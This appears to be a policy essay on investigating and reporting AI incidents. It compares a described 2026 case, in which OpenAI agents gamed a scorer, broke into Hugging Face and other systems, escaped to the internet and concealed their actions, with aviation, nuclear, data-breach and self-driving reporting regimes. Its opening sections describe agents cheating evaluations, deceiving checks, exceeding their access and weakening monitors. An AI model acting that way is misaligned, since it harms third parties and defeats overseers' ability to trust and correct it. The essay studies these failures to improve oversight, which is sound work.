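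METR's main contribution was to explain what the agents were trying to do. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because the test was faulty, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They already had a way to work out the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had not switched on.

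Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts suggested that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI's own report puts more weight on their search for datasets and solutions. The motive affects the remedy, because removing impossible tasks might have stopped the agents, but hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

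The reports also help clarify whom the agents were trying to deceive. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena as saying that the goal "wasn’t just to cheat, but to hide it", and describes the agents as hiding from OpenAI's staff. METR's evidence mostly shows agents trying to deceive the automated scorer. The agents did try to conceal what they had done, but deceiving a scorer is weaker evidence of a plan to escape human oversight than hiding from staff would be.

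### What METR could see

The METR team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. It had originally agreed to two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set of transcripts. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

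The extra access changed their conclusions. For example, they had assumed that a name appearing throughout the messages referred to a project phase, but on their last visit they learned that it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work.

The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They therefore could not repeat the attack under different conditions, as Anthropic did with its own incidents. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

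OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they disclose that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

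The agreement left out several important matters:

- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could change it
- whether the agents would do something more harmful in other circumstances
- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs worked
- what the agents did after July 13, when they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

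The last of these also creates some doubt about the evidence. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained control of systems that might have let them alter it. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but could not rule it out.

Some of what remains unknown has little to do with the AI being opaque. An investigator could ask OpenAI's staff why they let the test continue on June 27. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) criticised OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

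### When the conditions are not enough

OpenAI's first repair shows why it can be risky to fix only the weaknesses involved in a failure. On July 5 the company discovered that agents had taken control of the package server. It took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses the agents had used and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Two days later an agent reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software.

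The responders did not fully understand what had happened, since their leaders had not grasped the significance of the message board. But even a complete account of the earlier break-in would not have revealed a flaw that nobody had yet found. Unlike a worn axle, an agent can look for another route when one is blocked, so blocking a route works only if the agent has no others or stops looking for them.

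A remedy can also wear off. Anthropic tested a reminder telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that its task did not name. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading the reminder. Anthropic did not know how to make the effect last.

Sometimes a behaviour has two plausible explanations that call for different responses. Suppose an agent treats a routine instruction as permission to weaken the safety monitor watching it. The agent may have been trying too hard to finish its task or trying to avoid oversight.

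The developer can remove agents' ability to change their monitors without knowing why this agent did so. If it was merely too persistent in pursuing its task, that restriction and clearer instructions may be enough. But if it was trying to avoid oversight, the developer would have to worry about every other control it could reach, and about whether to use the model at all. Repeated tests might help distinguish these explanations, for example by checking whether agents still weaken a monitor when doing so doesn't help with the task. The results could still be misleading if the model recognises the test.

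Finding the conditions that led to a failure is therefore most useful when people can remove them completely, as Anthropic can by disconnecting a test from the internet. It is less useful when the agent can find another way to do the same thing, or when a developer has to predict how the agent will behave in a new setting.

### Comparison with an accident board

After an aircraft crash, National Transportation Safety Board investigators can examine the wreckage and may find a crack in a failed part, much as Rankine did with broken axles. Investigators cannot recognise a comparable fault by looking at an AI model's weights. An aircraft also has a flight recorder that runs separately from the controls and can survive a crash. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is its transcript, but the developer chooses what the transcript records, and agents have tried to falsify it.

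Investigators of an AI failure can run the failed system again thousands of times. This is a large advantage over accident boards, which have to rely on simulators and tests of similar parts. METR, at least, lost this advantage when OpenAI locked away its research model. The precaution was understandable because the model had just attacked another company, but letting investigators run a copy on isolated computers might have preserved the evidence without much additional danger.

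The board also has legal powers that METR lacks. It can demand documents and testimony, and it decides what to publish about the cause. Manufacturers and airlines contribute experts to its investigations, but they don't write its conclusions. METR depended on OpenAI to cooperate, as Britain's railway inspectors depended on railway companies before 1871.

The terms of voluntary access vary a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. The company has since agreed to much wider access for METR's investigation of Claude's break-ins. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and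 the two sides can extend it.

Anthropic's agreement shows that a company can voluntarily allow a serious investigation. But a company with more to hide can refuse, or agree only to questions it expects to answer well.

### Investigators who can compel evidence

Some critics of the Hugging Face investigation want an independent body with powers like the accident board's. Congress could require an investigation whenever an incident passed a set level of severity, so the developer would not choose the investigators, the dates or the questions. The body could order a company to preserve a model, hand over complete logs and make its staff available.

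Lawmakers have so far focused on powers other than investigating failures. Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters (2026). The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. Another bill would let federal authorities halt AI models. Audits might have found the weak package server before the attack, but a security auditor may not be able to work out why 700 agents attacked another company.

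The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, request access to the model itself and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers are mainly for checking whether a developer has complied with the law or for assessing systemic risks. A company that could be fined may be less open than one helping to establish a cause, which is one reason aviation separates accident investigators from regulators.

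Developers can reasonably object that an investigation could expose valuable or dangerous information. Logs may contain users' private conversations, methods for breaking into computers and details of how a company trains its models. Stolen weights would let someone else run the model without its safeguards. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at the developer's premises or use a restricted connection, so that the most sensitive material never leaves. METR's visits show this is practical. Some details could also be kept confidential, but investigators rather than the developer should decide which omissions are justified.

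Expertise is a harder problem, because few people outside the leading companies know how to investigate a large group of AI agents, and those companies can usually pay them more than a government can. The developer's researchers also know things about the model and its records that outsiders would take weeks to discover. A board could borrow these researchers, as aviation investigators borrow engineers from manufacturers, but it would need enough staff of its own to recognise a misleading answer. It would also need its own computing budget. METR's team used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days on a single incident, even though it could not run the main model.

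## What happens after a report, and whether harm falls

An investigator who finds out why a system failed usually can't order changes to it. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates, and getting from a finding to a change takes five steps.

| Step | What happens | In American aviation |
|---|---|---|
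| Recommendation | Investigators tell a named body what to change | The NTSB sends the FAA numbered recommendations |
| Answer | That body accepts or refuses, with reasons | The government has 90 days to reply |
| Check | Someone confirms that the change happened | The NTSB keeps a recommendation open until it has judged the response |
| Alert | Everyone who runs a similar system hears about the danger | The FAA and manufacturers send notices to airlines |
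| Order or recall | An authority restricts use until someone fixes the fault | The FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey |

The order can vary, since an alert may be urgent long before anyone knows what to recommend.

The NTSB made 14 recommendations after TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974. In one of them, included in the FAA's *NTSB Recommendations Relative to TWA Flight 514, December 1, 1974*, the NTSB asked the FAA to require controllers to issue safety advisories. Until then, a controller who saw an aircraft in danger could decide whether to warn its crew. It is easy to check whether the FAA adopted a recommendation this specific by looking for the new rule in the controllers' handbook.

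The FAA can refuse a recommendation, but it has to explain why. British railway companies before 1889 could simply carry on as before.

### What people knew before TWA 514

United Airlines had a near miss on the same approach six weeks before the TWA crash, and there had been warning even before that. The NTSB's accident report, which the FAA (2022) has republished, shows that the underlying problem was already several years old.

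When controllers told a crew it was "cleared for the approach", they generally meant that the crew was now responsible for staying clear of the ground, but some pilots thought it meant they could descend at once. The US Air Force questioned the FAA's procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA called the situation potentially disastrous in a letter to the FAA.

The FAA promised to study the problem. That December it told controllers to guard against misunderstandings by giving pilots altitude limits wherever the terrain required them. It planned to move these instructions into its handbooks, and cancelled the notice in June 1971. The handbook in force in 1974 contained such a rule, but FAA witnesses argued that it did not apply to flight 514 because the flight was not a "radar arrival", a term the handbook didn't define. The FAA had responded to TWA's warning, but nobody had made sure that the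 response solved the problem.

The United crew reported their near miss through a confidential programme that the airline had started in January 1974. United investigated, contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower, and came to believe that controllers would clear flights for this approach only when they were about 30 nautical miles from the airport, and would monitor them on radar unless the controllers were too busy. United decided that it didn't need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent a notice only to its own pilots.

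On December 1, a Dulles controller cleared flight 514 for its approach when it was 44 miles from the airport, and nobody warned the crew in time that they were too low. If the tower had agreed to United's understanding, the agreement had broken down in less than six weeks.

The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, an account of the lessons from the crash, suggests that wider circulation of United's findings might have prevented it. That seems plausible but far from certain. The TWA captain noticed during the descent that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet, but decided it no longer applied. United's notice had addressed this error by telling pilots to check the other minimum altitudes before descending. About half an hour before the crash, another crew had been unsure about a similar clearance, asked the controller for a safe altitude and landed without trouble.

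### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the reactor's manufacturer and the regulator had both investigated a very similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The pressure fell, but the water level rose in the tank that controls the pressure, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and interfered with the emergency pumps. The plant was running at only 9% power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. There were no serious consequences.

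On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also trusted the water level reading, and cut the emergency water flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, and much of the reactor core was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not cut the flow.

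Several people had seen this coming:

- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, wrote that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have damaged the fuel if the plant had been at full power.
- Another warning inside the company, 13 months before the accident, asked for clearer instructions to operators. It "fell between the cracks".
- An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake.
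- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent a similar analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. The manufacturer took nine months to reply.

Nobody passed these warnings on to the companies running the plants. The President's Commission found that Babcock & Wilcox also did not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a Davis-Besse shift supervisor recalls watching the television news in disbelief that the staff at Three Mile Island had not known about the problem.

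An alert might not have been enough, even if one had been sent. At Three Mile Island, analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened reports from other plants. A report could take several months to reach the training department, and several more could pass before anyone there read it. The department held one two-hour class a year on incidents at other plants. An urgent notice from the regulator might have moved faster, but somebody at the plant would still have had to turn it into new instructions and training.

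The company had also failed to learn from its own experience at the plant. After a relief valve stuck open there in 1978, it installed an indicator light in the control room. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so during the accident it misled the operators about whether the valve was shut. Testing the light with a stuck valve would have revealed the problem.

GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but, given its approach to licensing, did not consider most of them important. The agency had concentrated on large leaks, which fit its idea of a serious accident, so it was less likely to act on a warning about a small one. After the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which, among other things, studies events at every plant and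 sends the lessons to the others.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX case is different because the regulator did warn everyone. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not explained the software in the pilots' manual.

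The same aircraft had behaved the same way the day before. That crew regained control by switching off the electric motor that adjusts the tail, and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the crew's log entry mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings, but not that they had switched off the motor or that a stall warning had continued throughout the flight. The mechanics who prepared the aircraft for its final flight therefore lacked the most important details.

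On November 7, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this kind of failure to their flight manuals. It did not name MCAS or require a repair. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The House transportation committee made this estimate public a year later and described it in its 2020 report on the aircraft.

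The FAA nevertheless let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Airlines had only a few hundred of the aircraft then, so most of the estimated risk lay decades ahead, and waiting a few months may have looked reasonable. On March 10, 2019, MCAS forced down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

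The step that failed was the FAA's order, which relied on pilots to recognise the fault and follow the procedure. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand, and they later switched the motor back on. The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had not properly considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots.

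A temporary measure needs testing as much as a permanent one does, especially when the regulator's own estimate shows how much harm could follow if it fails. This is easier to see now than it was in December 2018, and grounding an airliner is very expensive.

### What AI rules require after a report

California's SB 53 requires little after a report arrives. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report. The office or the attorney general may then send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

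That list of recipients leaves out other developers, companies that use the model and anyone the incident harmed. The reporting section does not require officials to recommend a correction or the developer to make one. But large developers must publish safety frameworks that cover how they respond to critical safety incidents, so one that ignored its own framework could still face a penalty.

From 2027 the office must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on January 1. That summary may be very short, since state officials decided that even the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. An annual summary is also too slow to serve as a warning. The TWA crash came six weeks after United's near miss, and the second 737 MAX crash came 19 weeks after the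 first.

California may eventually receive fewer reports directly. The office can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with that rule instead, even if it doesn't require a report to California. This would spare companies from reporting twice, but the state would depend on federal officials to pass on what they learned.

European authorities have stronger powers to order changes. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a national authority that learns of a serious incident involving a high-risk system must take appropriate measures within seven days, which can include a recall. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. A developer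 could fix its own system and leave its competitors exposed to the same fault.

A recall also works differently for AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer within hours. If the company has released the weights, it can't retrieve copies that other people have downloaded, so an alert may be the only way to reach those people.

### Sharing between companies

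The main private arrangement is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses in models, threats to those models, and dangerous capabilities such as hacking or acting autonomously. Recipients may use it only for specified safety and security purposes.

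The group says the agreement has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no figures or examples that would let an outsider judge them. Many organisations that might need a warning are outside the agreement, including Hugging Face and the Australian agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered. The group hopes to admit more developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

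The Forum shares the concern that a broad duty would produce too many reports, and thinks that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels like this one. It also worries that companies will share less if sharing obliges them to file an official report. United's experience supports part of this argument, since a confidential programme revealed the near miss. But the airline then had to decide for itself whether anybody else needed to know, and wrongly decided that nobody did.

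The events of July 2026 suggest how useful an alert could be for AI. After the attack on Hugging Face became a public scandal, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins it had missed, which is one of several reasons to think that developers have similar weaknesses. A short confidential notice, sent as soon as OpenAI understood that agents were escaping through an internal software server, could have prompted other companies to check their own servers without naming OpenAI or explaining how to exploit the flaw.

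Wei and Heim describe one possible model for getting such notices to the right people, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of events such as pollution and railway accidents through a single contact point and forwards them to the relevant agencies. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They criticise some state laws for limiting the sharing of developers' assessments of internally used models, because a state agency may lack both the expertise and the authority to act on what it receives. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed suitable agreements.

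GovAI's proposal would require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and authorities to follow up. When the failure involves an AI agent, authorities should check that the repair works, not just read the developer's promise to make it. OpenAI's first repair after its agents escaped lasted two days before another agent found a different way out. An independent tester could try to reproduce the original failure, vary the conditions and look for other ways out before the developer resumed the work.

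Responding to reports takes staff, and the Frontier Model Forum is right that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond. Some of that capacity already exists, though. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing regulators may be able to handle many of the risks that reports reveal without new AI-specific powers.

### Evidence from data breaches

The most direct evidence that a reporting duty can reduce harm comes from US state laws that make companies disclose data breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) studied identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted these laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states without one.

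Romanosky and colleagues estimated that state data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. A reduction of this kind can occur even while identity theft is rising. For example, if complaints rose from 100 to 110 in states that adopted a law and from 100 to 117 in states that did not, the adopting states would have about 6% fewer complaints than expected without the law.

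The estimate is fragile, because an earlier version of the study, from 2008, used fewer years of data and found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. A letter about a breach may prompt people to notice and report a fraud they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

Economists have since found a more technical problem with this kind of comparison, which is that states that adopted a law early can end up in the comparison group for those that adopted one later. If the early laws' effects were still growing, the result can be misleading. Bisogni and Asghari (2020) used a different statistical method and data up to 2017 and still found a slight reduction in identity theft.

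Kesari's 2023 study found the 10.1% fall where companies had to tell the attorney general. It compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states whose combined earlier trend matched its own. The effect depended on what the law required. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. According to Wei and Heim, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

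Based on these studies, a modest benefit is fairly likely, at least from well-designed laws. The benefit may not carry over to AI, because people who hear about a breach can freeze their credit or change a password, while a confidential report about an AI agent gives the public nothing to act on. The attorney general result is more relevant to AI because it probably reflects deterrence.

### The dispute over hospitals

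Hospitals have collected millions of incident reports but have achieved much less with them than aviation has. In *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016), the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that healthcare had copied aviation's reporting systems without copying the work that makes them useful. Hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated the number of reports as a measure of safety. In aviation, Macrae wrote, a report matters mainly because it can prompt specialists to investigate a risk and get people to make changes.

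International experts whom Mitchell and colleagues interviewed for a 2016 study similarly complained of hospitals that processed reports poorly and took too little visible action afterwards. Staff who never see a result have less reason to file another report, so failures at this stage can eventually leave hospitals with few new reports.

Comparing hospitals doesn't settle whether reporting helps. Howell and colleagues (2015) found no significant relationship between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates. But a hospital may report more because it is more dangerous or because its staff are more conscientious, and the two effects could cancel out. Most hospital deaths are also unrelated to the errors that staff report. Macrae's criticism is better supported than the stronger claim that reporting doesn't work, because few hospitals have tried it properly.

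### Why aviation's record doesn't prove the case

Flying has become far safer since NASA began collecting confidential reports in 1976, but too much else changed at the same time to tell how much the reports contributed. Werfelman (2024) describes how the TWA crash prompted calls for confidential reporting, terrain warning systems and changes in air traffic control. The FAA told airlines to install ground proximity warnings by December 1975. It also changed the rules for pilots and controllers, and gave controllers an automatic alert when an aircraft strayed from its expected altitude. Chart makers showed minimum altitudes more clearly.

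The FAA calls the warning system the most significant of these changes. It credits this system and its successor with helping to cut the rate of crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The NTSB thought such a warning would have saved flight 514. Pilots' reports may have helped engineers and regulators improve these safeguards, but the accident rate alone can't show how much.

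Researchers probably couldn't measure the effect of confidential reporting on fatal crashes by comparing countries that introduced it at different times, a method like the one used for breach laws. Countries around the world use the same aircraft and many of the same safety standards, and fatal crashes are too rare for a small effect to show up.

### A study that could show an effect for AI

Researchers would learn very little about whether harm fell by counting incident reports before and after a new law, because a good law should make companies report more. They would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as a random sample of an AI system's logs or a standard set of tests.

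They would also need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, using the conventional 5% limit for false alarms, a study needs roughly this many tasks in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the reporting duty.

| Failure rate without the duty | Reduction | Tasks needed in each group |
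|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | About 15 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | About 470,000 |
| 1 in 10, in deliberately difficult tests | 10% | About 13,500 |

A benefit as small as that of breach laws would be almost impossible to detect by checking ordinary use by hand. Difficult tests are more practical, although a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. The number of tasks needed is also larger than the table suggests, because tasks at one company resemble each other, so checking a million tasks at one bank would reveal little about other banks.

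There are too few frontier developers for a convincing experiment on whether mandatory reporting reduces failures, and most of them are subject to several reporting laws at once. Organizations that deploy AI systems are better subjects. An authority planning to introduce a reporting duty for several hundred hospitals could choose at random which ones started first and have independent testers examine the AI systems at all of them. If the hospitals that started early had fewer failures a year later than those still waiting, the duty would be the most likely reason.

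The same method could test what happens after a report. For minor faults, the authority could send half the hospitals an immediate alert with a follow-up visit, and the other half its usual newsletter. Three months later, testers would check how many hospitals in each group still had the fault. The authority would have to warn every hospital about serious dangers immediately.

Such a trial should focus on faults that each hospital has to fix itself, like giving an agent access to records it doesn't need. If the developer corrected a shared model for every customer, both groups would improve equally, and the trial would show no effect even if a hospital's report had led to the correction. To study faults in a shared model, researchers would have to follow each case from the first report to the repair and find out whether the developer already knew about the fault.

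## Automated driving as a working example

Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA has several times followed a fault from the first reports to a repair, and in November 2026 it began checking whether one of those repairs had worked. The newer AI laws have no comparable track record.

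### Who reports, and when

The reporting duty comes from an order that NHTSA issued in June 2021 and has amended three times. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must pay attention throughout.

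Manufacturers of vehicles or equipment with either technology must report, and so must companies that operate vehicles with automated driving systems. Individual vehicle owners do not have to. The duty begins only once NHTSA has named a company in the order and served the order on it, so a start-up that NHTSA has overlooked does not have to report.

A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it began. A company therefore can't leave out a crash just because the system handed back control, or the driver took over, just before impact.

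| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only other property damage | By the 15th of the next month, with an exception for some damage of $1,000 or less | No report |

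The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. This leaves less room for delay than the AI laws do, since a company can't put off its report by continuing to investigate. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

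The first version of the order gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update after ten days. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) reports that the 2023 amendment introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes. In 2025 NHTSA gave companies five days to report all serious crashes and stopped requiring reports when a crash with a Level 2 system led only to a tow.

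FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes NHTSA's chief counsel as saying the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process". Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the order's survival but objected that the new version dropped some useful reports and did little about under-reporting. The order expires in April 2028. In 2026, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* asked for approval to collect the reports for three more years.

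### From crash reports to a recall

In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving Waymo's cars. Waymo had reported the collisions under the order, and NHTSA had learned of other incidents, such as cars driving in the wrong lane, from public sources. Seven of the collisions were with gates or chains across the road, and any one of these might have looked like an isolated mistake on its own.

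Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more collisions of this kind. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company was already working on the problem when the investigation began. It finished updating its fleet in December 2024 and filed a recall in May 2025.

The recall came more than four months after the repair. No car went back to a workshop, because Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely. A recall still matters in such a case because it creates a public record of the fault and the remedy that NHTSA can check later. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 after 14 months, citing two recalls and its own analysis of the data.

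| Waymo recall | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wrongly predicted how a towed vehicle would move | 444 |
| June 2024 | Could fail to avoid a pole | 672 |
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 |

The numbers have grown mostly because Waymo's fleet has grown. A fault in shared software affects every car that runs it, unlike a worn part, which may affect only some of the cars in a recall.

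### The school bus fault

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off.

When a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, Waymo didn't have to report it under the order because the car hit nothing. NHTSA learned of it from the news and opened an investigation on October 17. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no crashes, but NHTSA reasoned that there had very probably been others because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

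Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus incidents to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17.

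The safety researcher Philip Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* why Waymo had not found or fixed the problem before the publicity. Waymo's chronology partly answers this. According to the company, its own monitoring caught the first known case on September 22, and the behaviour had not occurred before the new release. But the chronology doesn't show how quickly Waymo would have acted if nobody had filmed its cars.

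Waymo did not file a recall when it finished the update. Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the district said that five of these cases happened after Waymo had assured it that an update would solve the problem. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later.

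The cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs a case in Austin on January 12, 2026, partly from the bus's camera footage. The Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

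The immediate cause was a person's wrong answer, although from the outside the incident looks like the old fault. Even a perfect repair to the car's predictions might not have prevented it. An authority therefore has to investigate new cases, not only count them, to find out whether a fault has recurred.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

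This doesn't prove that the update failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, while the later incidents could have built up over a much longer period. Still, a complete fix should have left very few incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and not every violation leads to a citation.

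### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers from the consulting firm Exponent later found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its software was designed to make the car pull over after some collisions, so other Cruise cars could have done the same. Cruise was not to blame for the first impact, but a systematic fault in its driving system caused the dragging.

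Cruise met with several agencies the next day and sent NHTSA its first written report. The report described the collision but not the dragging, and neither did the follow-up ten days after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Staff had planned to rely on a video of the crash to show officials what had happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody told the officials what they had missed.

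California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's permits, said it heard about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the complete footage and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video on October 3.

| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
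| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which Cruise admitted filing a false report |

Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a company of its size. Losing its permits hurt it far more. By the end of November 2023, Cruise had taken all its cars off the road, recalled 950 of them for a software update and lost its chief executive. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it, though it blamed the cost and growing competition.

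Cruise's first report could have misled NHTSA even if every sentence in it was accurate. Anyone who read it would have concluded that a reckless human driver had caused the injuries, and would have had little reason to examine Cruise's software. If a company files no report, someone may notice the omission when the police or a newspaper describes the crash. An incomplete report is harder to notice because the crash appears to have been reported properly.

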